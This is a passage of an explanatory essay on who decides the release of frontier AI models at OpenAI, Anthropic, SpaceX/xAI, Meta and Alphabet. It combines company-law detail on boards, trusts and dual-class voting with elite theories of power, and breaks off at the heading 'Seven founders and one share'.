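# Who decides when frontier AI is released: power inside companies whose governance is disputed

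## What a release decision is and who can take part in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on training computation. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which few companies can afford. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Alphabet owns Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Meta owns Facebook and builds its own models. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

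A release decision is a choice to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a frontier model, to start using it inside the firm, or to pause its training. This definition covers more than public release because people inside a firm can decide much about a model before any customer sees it.

### From training to general release

Pausing a model's training is a release decision, even though the firm has nothing to sell yet. To train a model, engineers pass an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network for weeks or months, while a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training, with feedback from people and rewards for completed tasks, produces a model that can answer questions or carry out work on a computer. Whoever allots the firm's chips can stop the training run before it begins by giving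 the chips to another project, and research managers can pause it once it is under way.

Staff can start using a model as soon as a version works, for instance to write the company's own software, and outsiders may not know that it exists. A model that can break into computer networks can do so from inside the firm before it is launched. Security staff can ask for limits on which employees may use the model and which machines it can reach, but whether they can require those limits depends on the firm.

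Testing has usually begun by then. Employees and outside specialists try to find out what the model can do in dangerous fields, such as whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. Testers seldom make the decision. They report their findings, other people turn these into a recommendation, and somebody more senior accepts or rejects it. At OpenAI, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A separate Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, can halt the release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. So at least four sets of people can object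 to the same model, but with different powers. Testers can report their objections, advisers can recommend against release, the chief executive can refuse it, and the committee can block it even if he approves.

A firm willing to release a model may begin by limiting access. It may give the model to a few chosen customers or government testers, or sell a version with the riskiest functions switched off. Executives decide who gets access, and they can keep a model at this stage for as long as they like.

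General release means that anyone can use the model, through an app or through a programming interface that lets other companies build on it. The firm can still restrict or withdraw the model if it runs only on computers the firm controls. Publishing the model's weights removes that option because other people copy the file and nobody can recall the copies, so the firm can fully stop a release only before publication.

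In practice, these stages overlap and repeat. Testers work on half-trained versions, staff use a model while others are still testing it, and firms keep changing models after launch, which starts the sequence again. It matters a good deal who hears about a problem early. An objection during training may only leave some chips idle and delay the schedule. By launch week, customers are waiting, and the people who object may be hearing of the model's dangers for the first time.

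### Stockholders, directors, officers and the rest

None of the stages above appears in company law, which deals in a different cast of characters.

Stockholders elect directors and vote on a few large questions such as mergers, but they do not ordinarily vote on products, including whether to launch an AI model. Owning a large share of a company also does not guarantee control of it. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the for-profit company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the nonprofit parent held 26%. But the nonprofit appoints every director, through special rights that Microsoft does not have.

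Directors sit on the board, which oversees the company and can normally appoint and dismiss its chief executive, the power that matters in a crisis. Officers, such as the chief executive and the president, run the business day to day and answer to the board. One person can be both a director and an officer. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of its directors, while his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. At SpaceX, Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Officers who sit on the board take part in supervising themselves, so stock exchanges normally want many of the directors to be independent, meaning they have no job at the company and no close business tie to it.

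A board can hand part of its work to a committee of a few directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is unusual because it belongs to the nonprofit's board but also oversees safety in the for-profit company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

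Trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people, not for their own gain. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of stock that has no economic value but carries the power to choose directors. The trust should have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company.

A nonprofit parent is an organisation without owners that controls a business. It has no shares, so nobody can buy it or vote out its directors as stockholders can, and the directors commonly choose their own successors. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because its leaders concluded that donations would never pay for frontier models. The subsidiary capped what investors could earn until the 2025 restructuring, which removed the cap but kept the nonprofit parent.

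### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of somebody else. Directors of an ordinary business corporation owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, so in practice it favours profit, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's mission. This difference was central to the argument over OpenAI's restructuring. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts a letter in which AI experts and legal scholars warned two state attorneys general that the plan then proposed would leave the key decision-makers without a primary duty to the charitable mission.

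A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the founders wrote into the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered its shares to the public, gives that benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". OpenAI Group shares its parent's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

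The word "balance" gives directors wide discretion. Under this rule, a board can defend holding a model back for a year because it might help criminals, and can probably also defend releasing it tomorrow because the revenue pays for safety research and sick people could use it. The board decides how to weigh the interests, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability noted in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Not everyone harmed by the board's choice can sue. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, pointed out in July 2025 that Delaware, unlike Nevada, does not give its attorney general independent standing to sue a PBC that departs from its purpose.

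Anthropic's founders reached a similar conclusion about the public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form they had chosen. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, directors of a PBC may lawfully weigh the public interest, but they are accountable only to stockholders, so the founders added the trust. If a board may lawfully either release or withhold a dangerous model, its decision depends heavily on who picks the directors.

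### Votes that do not count equally

In the simplest arrangement, each share carries one vote. Many technology companies instead issue several classes of shares, and founders keep the class with more votes per share. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a standard version, in which Class A shares, available to the public, carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten.

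A founder whose shares carry extra votes can hold a majority of the votes with a small fraction of the shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder then casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. In general, if a founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares and each carries *k* votes, while all other shares carry one, the founder's fraction of the vote is *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*). This exceeds one half when *f* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1), which for ten-vote shares is one-eleventh, or about 9%. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its shares went on public sale. Anthropic's founders use a different device, a single share whose weight the charter fixes at 50.1% of the general stockholder vote.

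Nasdaq calls a company a "controlled company" when a single person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. Such a company may skip some of the usual rules, including the rule that independent directors must run the search for new directors. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, KSL reported. The term covers different arrangements. SpaceX is a controlled company because of one man's votes, and Anthropic is one because of a trust whose members have no money in the firm. From the term alone, an investor can learn that outside stockholders cannot take over the board, but not how the people in control would treat a dangerous model.

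### Where the last word is in dispute

Governance is contested when two or more bodies or groups claim final authority over a firm, and their claims have been, or could be, tested against each other. SpaceX hardly fits this definition, because a director who opposed Musk over the release of a Grok model would owe his seat to Musk's votes, and no other body inside the company could keep him there. Meta is similar, since Mark Zuckerberg's shares give him a majority of the votes. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin need each other's votes for a majority, which leaves some room for a dispute between them, but neither faces a separate body that exists to defend a public mission.

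OpenAI and Anthropic do have such bodies. Their members are mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who have the power to put the company's public mission above investors' returns. In both companies they work alongside founders and investors with large claims of their own.

At OpenAI the claims have already conflicted. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the present arrangement for letting nearly the same people supervise themselves. It counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, of whom only Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano are not also voting members of the company's board. The overlap could also be a way for the Foundation to control the company, since parent organizations often put their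 own directors on a subsidiary's board for that purpose. The number of shared seats doesn't show which description is more accurate.

At Anthropic, the trustees and founders could come into conflict. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trust's majority may matter less than it appears to if decisions about releasing models never go to the board. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

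| Firm | Legal form | Who formally chooses the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, on the stock market since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority of seats; stockholders for the rest, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| Alphabet | Public for-profit company | Stockholders, with extra votes for the founders' shares |
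| Meta | Public for-profit company | Stockholders, with extra votes for Zuckerberg's shares |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Public for-profit company, incorporated in Texas | Holders of ten-vote shares for a majority of seats, all stockholders for the rest; Musk controls both votes |

The right-hand column shows formal authority, meaning the right to decide under law, a charter, a contract or company policy. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and other people can have it, such as the staff who hold the test results and draft the options.

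Because the two can differ, it helps to look for power in a particular order. The first step is to choose a test of power, since without one it is easy to assume that whoever has the most senior title decides. The next is to read the charter to see who may appoint and remove whom. After that, one can trace the money, because a firm that supplies capital or chips may be able to force a result without holding a board seat, and follow the release procedure from the testers upwards to see who can stop a question from going further. The conclusions are provisional until one checks them against decisions that people actually fought over, and outsiders have little other evidence. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the quality of a company's governance is very difficult to judge, since companies have to disclose so little, and a fight often brings the documents out.

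## How to tell who has power: the tests that elite theory offers

Sociologists and political scientists have argued for more than a century about how to find out who runs a town, a party or a country. Much of the argument was about American cities in the 1950s and 1960s. Some researchers, whom textbooks call elitists, repeatedly found a small set of businessmen in charge. Others, the pluralists, found several groups sharing power. They also disagreed about what counted as evidence, and anyone trying to find out who runs an AI company soon faces the same question.

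Many writers still start from a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl, a pluralist, proposed in 1957. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl expressed A's power over B, for a given step, as *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the probability that B takes the step if A acts and *p*₂ is the probability that B takes it if A does nothing. Suppose a company would delay a model with a probability of 70% if its safety committee objected and 10% if the committee kept quiet. The committee's power over the delay is then 0.6. But if the software was not ready and the company was going to delay anyway, both probabilities are close to 1 and the committee's power is close to zero, even though it objected and a delay followed.

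The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, thinks these equations never proved useful. He is probably right if the aim is measurement, because nobody can watch the same decision happen twice, with and without the objection. The subtraction is still a good reminder that an observer who credits the committee with the delay needs some idea of what would have happened without the objection.

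### Positions, and the drift towards rule by a few

The quickest method is to list the important posts and see who fills them. The sociologist C. Wright Mills did this for the whole United States in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that the people at the top of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of the federal government made the big national decisions. He studied their families, schooling and careers, and concluded that they formed a single elite, partly because they had similar backgrounds and partly because they moved from one hierarchy to another. The textbook chapter *Theories of Power and Society* gives the example of corporate executives who become cabinet members. In Mills's account, Congress dealt with questions of middling importance, and ordinary citizens had little say in large ones.

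Domhoff points out that counting posts was only part of what Mills did, but pluralists objected even to that part. They said that nobody can infer a policy-maker's decisions from his social origins or career. This seems right as far as it goes, since two bankers' sons can disagree about a war. A list of posts at an AI firm is easy to make from public documents and shows who could take part in a decision. It would show that Chris Liddell sits on the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, but not whether he has ever changed the date of a release.

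Mills assumed that the people at the top of an institution control it. Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, had tried to explain why they do, even where the rules give control to somebody else. For *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. He chose them because they believed in democracy, so if a few leaders ran even these parties, he could expect a few leaders to run almost any organization.

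Michels argued that a party's thousands of members cannot meet to settle every question, so they appoint officials. The officials work full time, learn the procedures, and control the party's money and newspapers. Most members are busy and fairly grateful that someone else is doing the work, so they stop coming to meetings. After some years the officials know far more than anyone who might replace them, and they have come to depend on their jobs. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

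"Law" is too strong a word for Michels's claim, because *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, described an American printers' union in which two parties competed and members regularly voted the governing party out. But his mechanism is still worth looking for in an AI company. A company has no members who are supposed to rule it, so the test applies to the part-time directors and trustees who are supposed to oversee it. They rely on full-time executives for most of what they read. If Michels's mechanism is at work, their influence should shrink without any change to the charter. Briefings might start arriving after the decision, for instance, or executives might begin to suggest who should fill the next vacant board seat.

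### Asking people who matters

Floyd Hunter tried to find out who held power, regardless of official post, by asking people. In *Community Power Structure* (1953) he studied Atlanta, which he disguised as "Regional City". He gathered lists of prominent people from local organisations and asked a panel of judges who knew the city to pick the most influential, which gave him forty names. He then asked many of the forty, in interviews, which of the others they would want backing a major project. Businessmen dominated the list, and only four of the forty held government posts. Hunter concluded that a small group of business leaders settled the city's main policies informally and that public officials mostly carried them out.

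Such interviews collect beliefs about power, which may be wrong. If everyone in town thinks the banker runs things, he will rank first whether he does or not. The researcher also partly assumes that leaders exist, because asking for ten will produce ten names even in a town that nobody leads. Dahl complained in 1958 that neither Hunter nor Mills had seriously tried to examine a range of specific cases.

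Hunter may still have been right about Atlanta. According to *power structure research*, a page on Domhoff's site Who Rules America?, later studies of the city that examined decisions as well as reputations supported him, and the two methods identified the same people in other places too. Domhoff sides with Hunter in this dispute, so one might give his summary slightly less weight. But if he is right that the methods agree so often, asking people who has power is less flawed than the pluralists thought.

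Fame is the obvious source of error when judging power at an AI company by reputation. Journalists write about chief executives, so an outsider asked to name the most powerful person at OpenAI will say Sam Altman, even if they know nothing about how the company releases models. Staff in separate teams are better informants, especially if the interviewer asks each of them for an example of that power being used. A reputation for power can also create it. An engineer who believes that the chief executive will overrule any objection may never raise one, which lets the chief executive get his way.

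### Dahl's conditions and the study of New Haven

Dahl's main complaint about theories of a ruling elite was that their supporters could rescue them from any evidence. If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to be a ruling elite, as Dahl wrote in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if the hidden leaders do not fit either, that others stand behind those. He therefore set three conditions for showing that a ruling elite exists:

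1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key decisions on which the group's preferences run against those of any other likely group.
3. In those cases the group's preferences regularly prevail.

People most often skip the condition about disagreement. If founders and safety staff both want to release a model and the company releases it, an observer learns nothing about which of them has power.

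Dahl also warned that a group with the potential to control decisions may not actually control them. A group's effectiveness depends on its unity as well as its resources, so a divided group can lose to a united one with fewer resources. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who need each other's votes at Alphabet, could have this problem if they disagreed. He also cautioned against generalising from one kind of decision. An executive who sets a model's price may have no say over whether it is safe enough to sell.

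Dahl applied his own method to New Haven, Connecticut, and reported the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). In 1957, the city's fifty largest property owners made up less than one-sixteenth of one per cent of its taxpayers but held nearly a third of its assessed property, so if wealth brought control, it should have shown there. Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and identified the people who had successfully started or vetoed proposals. Only a few people had much direct influence of this kind, but they were mostly different people in each field, and the richest citizens had less of it than their money would suggest.

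He considered whether a secret group of rich men ran the city, and rejected the idea. He and his colleagues interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in various decisions. None of them hinted at such a group, and several years of investigation turned up no other sign of one. He added that scholars who claimed to have found secret rule in other cities had uncovered it without much difficulty.

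He found instead that the pattern of power changed over time. Before 1953, separate sets of leaders each ran their own field and mostly left one another alone. A coalition of leaders then briefly bargained as near equals, before Mayor Richard Lee put himself at the centre of a "grand coalition of coalitions". The political parties, meanwhile, fought each other under election rules. All of these patterns could exist inside an AI company. A research head might control training and a product head the launch, each deferring to the other, until a chief executive takes over both decisions. An observer who studied only one year, or only launches, would miss part of this pattern.

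Dahl also distinguished between holding one advantage and holding several. In old New Haven, the same families had the money, the education and the public offices. By the 1950s, different people held these advantages, and he thought this made rule by one group much harder. Elon Musk holds both offices and votes at SpaceX, which looks more like old New Haven.

Menges (1968), in *Ruling Elite Theories and Research Methods*, accepted the pluralists' criticism of other approaches but acknowledged that their decisional method also has weaknesses. A researcher has to choose which decisions are important and when each one began. Domhoff re-examined New Haven in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and argued that business leaders had laid the groundwork for redevelopment before Lee took it up. A researcher studying a frontier model could easily date the release decision too late in the same way. A chief executive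 may approve a launch that became very hard to stop months earlier, when somebody else gave the model half of the company's chips.

### Questions that nobody raises

The best-known reply to Dahl came in 1962 from the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz. They said that he had looked only at proposals that reached a decision, although some people have the power to stop a proposal from coming up at all. In one of their examples, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy of his college at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing there, so the minutes would show no dispute.

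A non-decision occurs when something settles a matter before it reaches the people entitled to decide it. It need not involve fear. For example, a company might require a safety review for every new model but not for a minor update, and a product manager might label a much stronger model an update. The safety committee would then have no chance to decide, and because no vote took place, a count of contested decisions would leave the case out.

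*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argues that a person can win without exercising power. In one example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man halts. If he is a soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference. In another, a man rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him. The paper calls this force, not power, because the man did not do as he was told. By its definition, power exists only when two people want different things and one gives way because he fears losing something he values more than what he gives up.

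Their definition is useful for thinking about a board and a chief executive, though it differs from ordinary speech, in which dismissing somebody is a plain use of power. Suppose the board wants to hold back a model. If the chief executive already agrees, the delay is no evidence of the board's power. If he refuses and the board dismisses him, its threat has failed, whatever happens next. The board has power over him, in this sense, if he wants to release the model but holds it back for fear of dismissal. This requires him to know what the board wants and believe it would really dismiss him. He must also regard dismissal as a worse loss than the delay, which he may not if he could start a rival company the next morning.

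The same article warns about anticipated reactions. If a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, Congress will enact them all, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, if a chief executive accepts every recommendation from a safety team, the team may be recommending only what he will accept. Anticipation can also hide the power of people who seem to do nothing. If a chief executive doesn't submit a model because he expects the safety committee to block it, the committee has affected the release without meeting. According to Baldwin, Dahl later added A's preferences to his definition of power, partly to make such cases easier to handle.

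It is hard to prove that a non-decision happened, since there are countless things a company never discussed, most of them because nobody cared. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) makes the related criticism that the idea fails to distinguish issues that somebody covertly suppressed from issues that a general bias in the system kept out.

Comparing similar cases can help reveal power that keeps an issue from being raised. In a 1971 study, the political scientist Matthew Crenson examined why some American cities were slow to act against air pollution. East Chicago, Indiana, passed a clean air law in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, whose air was about as dirty, waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel. Crenson argued that the company hardly had to campaign, because local politicians expected it to object and avoided the subject. The same test can be applied to AI companies.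 If two firms have models with similar risks and only one firm's board ever discusses those risks, it is reasonable to ask why the other board does not. The reason may be innocent, so researchers also need a witness or a document, such as a draft objection that its author never sent.

### Lukes and shaped preferences

The sociologist Steven Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz had not gone far enough, because their account of power still required a grievance, even an unspoken one. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the powerful can prevent grievances from forming. According to CESRAN's *Book Review*, they do this by shaping what people perceive and prefer, so that people accept their role in the existing order. People usually call this the third dimension of power, after winning decisions and controlling the agenda. *Lukes on power* (2010) lists his emphasis on sources of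 power other than coercion among his main contributions.

This makes agreement hard to interpret. A laboratory's safety researchers may support a launch because they have examined the evidence and think the model is safe, or because they have spent three years among colleagues who all think a safety-minded company must stay at the frontier, and own shares that will be worth more if it does. Lukes would want to know which explanation is right, and we can't find out just by asking the researchers.

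The objection is that no evidence seems able to count against the theory. It treats staff as victims of power whether they complain or are content, because it attributes their contentment to a deeper kind of power. Anyone who says that people have been misled about their own interests also has to know what those interests are. Baldwin discusses Lukes's example of the steelworkers in Gary, who put up with polluted air. Lukes kept assuming that cleaner air would not cost them jobs. If it would have, some of them may have understood their position.

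In the second edition, published in 2005, Lukes conceded that people's interests are multiple and can conflict, that domination is only one kind of power, and that power over somebody can be good for them, as when a parent or teacher uses it. Baldwin also defends Dahl against critics who, he says, fixed on one of the six measures of influence in the New Haven study and gave the other five relatively little attention. He adds that the book discusses cases of the second and third dimensions of power. Dahl wrote, for instance, that leaders shape people's preferences as well as respond to them. He thought shaping preferences would be harder when leaders disagreed with one another, because citizens could then get their information from more than one side.

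The theory of shaped preferences can be tested. If employees hold a belief because of where they work, people who joined with different views should drift towards it, and some who leave should drift away from it. The belief should also be weaker in teams that regularly hear from outside critics. If researchers held the belief before the company hired them, and still hold it after selling their shares and moving to a university, the theory probably does not explain their view.

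### Owners, managers and chief executives

None of these studies was about a company, though many of the people suspected of holding power worked in companies. The classic book on who controls a company is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They defined control as the actual power to choose the board of directors or most of it, whether through votes or pressure. Among the 200 largest American corporations outside banking, they found that managers controlled 44%, with 58% of the group's wealth, because shareholdings were so scattered. Each stockholder owned too little to organise the others, and the managers in effect nominated the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

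AI companies mostly fit a different category in the same book. Berle and Means classed about a fifth of the corporations as controlled "through a legal device", such as shares without votes, a voting trust or a stack of holding companies. The founders' extra votes at Meta and Alphabet fit this category, and Anthropic's trust roughly does too. The test of who can choose the board still works, but Berle and Means were worried about managers who escaped stockholders' control and were not thinking of trustees who are meant to overrule stockholders for the public's benefit.

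Choosing the board is also only indirectly connected to deciding about a model. In *Power in Top Management Teams* (1992), the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein studied power among executives, using indirect measures for four sources of it. He measured structural power, which comes from rank, by titles, relative pay and the share of colleagues who outranked an executive. Ownership power covered the shares held by the executive and their family, and whether the executive was a founder or related to one. Expert power depended on the range of functions and positions an executive had worked in, and how well that background matched the firm's main problems. Prestige power covered seats on other boards, the standing of those boards, and an elite education. He checked these measures against executives' own perceptions of who had power.

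An outsider can collect much of this data for a listed company, but the measures suit a 1980s manufacturer better than an AI laboratory. A scientist who has spent her career training large models would score low on the range of functions, even though she might be the only person whose departure would delay the next model by six months. The scheme also ranks executives against one another, so it leaves out trustees and directors who have no job at the company. Finkelstein measured what people inside the firm bring to a dispute, which excludes what suppliers and investors bring, such as chips and money.

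Elite theorists also disagreed about whether power lasts. Michels expected leaders to entrench themselves. The economist Vilfredo Pareto, writing around the same time, thought that elites kept displacing one another. William Ocasio's *Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power* (1994) tested both ideas on chief executives at 120 American industrial corporations from 1960 to 1990. It found more support for circulation than for lasting entrenchment. Chief executives' ideas went out of date, and rivals, including some senior executives on the board, challenged them, particularly when the firm was doing badly.

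Ocasio's result is useful because it suggests that even a chief executive who has survived for years can be removed. But it tells us little about Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, because a rival who wins over the whole board still cannot remove a chief executive who elects the board. It might apply better to OpenAI and Anthropic, where bodies other than the chief executive can choose most of the directors.

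### What may not carry over

Dahl's argument that somebody would have talked is weaker for an AI company than for a city. Cities hold elections and publish much of what their councils do, and Dahl could talk to fifty people who had taken part in decisions and were free to describe them. An AI company can bind its staff to secrecy, and its most important meetings may leave no public record.

In Baldwin's view, the debate about cities was also a debate about democracy. It was news if a few men ran New Haven because voters were supposed to run it. We expect a few people to run a company, so the interesting questions are which people run it and whether those charged with the public mission can stop them.

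A more awkward problem is that there are few decisions to study. A city makes hundreds of decisions a year, while a company may release only a handful of frontier models, and perhaps one of those causes a serious dispute. If a chief executive and a safety committee were equally likely to win each dispute, the chief executive would still win three in a row one time in eight, so three straight wins prove little. The disputes that outsiders hear about are also unrepresentative, since they tend to be the ones that went badly wrong.

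Employees can also leave and take what they know to a competitor. New Haven residents who disliked a school policy could move away, but moving was expensive and did not make the next town better at building schools. Scarce researchers can therefore have a kind of influence that the community studies had little reason to look for.

### Questions to ask about an AI company

Researchers in each tradition tended to find what their method was suited to finding. Menges noticed in 1968 that theorists who believed in an upper class relied on reputations, while pluralists relied on decisions. Using several methods on the same firm, and knowing how each goes wrong, is safer.

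| Question | Method | Likely mistake | How the mistake shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the right to approve, delay or stop a model, and who appointed them? | Position | Taking a title for power | The person hears of decisions afterwards |
| Whom do staff in different teams say one has to persuade? | Reputation | Taking fame for power | Informants agree on a name but cannot give an example |
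| When people disagreed about a model, who got their way? | Decisions | Treating a few public fights as typical | One more case changes the answer |
| Which objections did people soften, drop or never send? | Non-decisions | Treating every silence as suppression | No witness, draft or comparable firm suggests that anyone wanted to object |
| Why do staff agree with the release policy? | Shaped preferences | Assuming that contented people have been fooled | They held the same view before they joined, or keep it after they leave |
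| Who can choose most of the board? | Control of the company | Assuming that whoever picks the directors also decides about models | Releases never reach the board |
| Who has the rank, shares, expertise and prestige? | Sources of executive power | Adding up figures that miss the scarce skill | People with low scores keep winning |
| Who has challenged the chief executive, and what happened to them? | Entrenchment or displacement | Taking long service for an unbreakable hold | Nobody has yet had a reason to challenge him |

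These tests will often give conflicting answers, which can show where to look next. Suppose a charter gives a committee the right to block any model, the staff all say that the head of research decides, and the committee has never blocked anything. Perhaps the committee agrees with him. Perhaps he fixes or shelves the models that it would block, in which case it has more power than the staff realise. Or perhaps it sees each model too late for blocking to be practical. It would help to know when the committee received its papers and what changes he made before he sent them.

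## Counting the votes: founders, stockholders and trustees at Anthropic

Investors who bought Anthropic shares in its public offering cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose who can vote, on what, and with what weight. Anthropic published its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it in November and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the offer price as $83 a share and reports the company's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale.

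The binding document is the charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation. A prospectus only summarises it. Companies often rewrite their charters just before a listing, so the date of any description matters. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the company's arrangements on 7 October and expected another amendment shortly before the offering, to give the founders special votes.

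For each class of stock, readers need to know who may hold it, whether it carries a share of the company's value, which directors it elects, what else it votes on and what would end it. Some of the answers may be in contracts that outsiders cannot see. According to loops, an older version of Anthropic's certificate required either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by the preferred stockholders to approve certain matters, which were listed in a secret agreement.

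### The five classes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes what each class is for.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic stake | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | Yes | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
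| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the single share | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the single share | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Class N stock converts into Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer can cast votes that the partner selling the stock could not. "General matters" include the election of any director whom the trust does not elect.

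Before the listing, ordinary common stockholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four, although one of its seats was vacant in October. After the listing, the trust still elects the majority, but everyone with a general vote, including Founder LLC, elects the rest, so the preferred investors have lost the only seat they filled on their own.

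Even with 49.9% of the votes, public investors evidently cannot be sure of winning any of the three remaining seats. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that Class A buyers cannot swing a director election "regardless of how they vote", so they evidently do not have cumulative voting. That method lets stockholders put all their votes on one candidate, and with three seats open, anybody with more than a quarter of the votes can be sure of one. Delaware companies use it only if their charters provide for it.

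### Why 50.1% is as good as all of it

A voter's share of the votes can be a poor guide to how often that voter changes the result. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in 1965 about the county board in Nassau County, New York, where six supervisors cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. A motion needed 16 of the 30 votes, so it passed whenever at least two of the three largest voters supported it and failed otherwise. The supervisor with three votes had a tenth of the total but could never change the result.

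A voter's swings are the combinations of other voters that lose without that voter but win when that voter joins. Voter *i*'s Banzhaf index, as people now call it, is the number of that voter's swings, *s*ᵢ, divided by the sum of everyone's swings. In Nassau County, the three largest voters each had an index of one-third and the other three had zero.

Suppose that a general vote at Anthropic needs a simple majority and that there are *n* stockholders besides Founder LLC. They can form 2ⁿ combinations, including the empty one. Even all of them together have only 49.9% of the votes, so every combination loses without Founder LLC and wins with it. Founder LLC therefore has 2ⁿ swings. A pension fund with a billion dollars of Class A stock has none, because joining a combination never changes whether that combination wins. Founder LLC's index is 1 and everybody else's is 0, as they would be if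 Founder LLC had 99% of the votes.

This advantage does not shrink when the company issues more stock. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, the Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts on the date chosen for each vote so that it always equals 50.1% of the total vote. If holders of Class A have *A* votes, the Class F share has (50.1/49.9) × *A*, slightly more than theirs combined. By contrast, a founder who casts 100 of a company's 190 votes through ten-vote shares loses the majority if the company issues 20 ordinary shares to pay for computers, because the total rises to 210.

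Many charters require two-thirds of the votes for certain amendments. Under such a rule, Founder LLC could block a proposal but not pass one alone. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted these shares the same way as the Class F share, they would have about 61.3%. To reach two-thirds, they would need another 5.4% of the total, or roughly one in seven of the votes held by others.

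### Seven founders and one share

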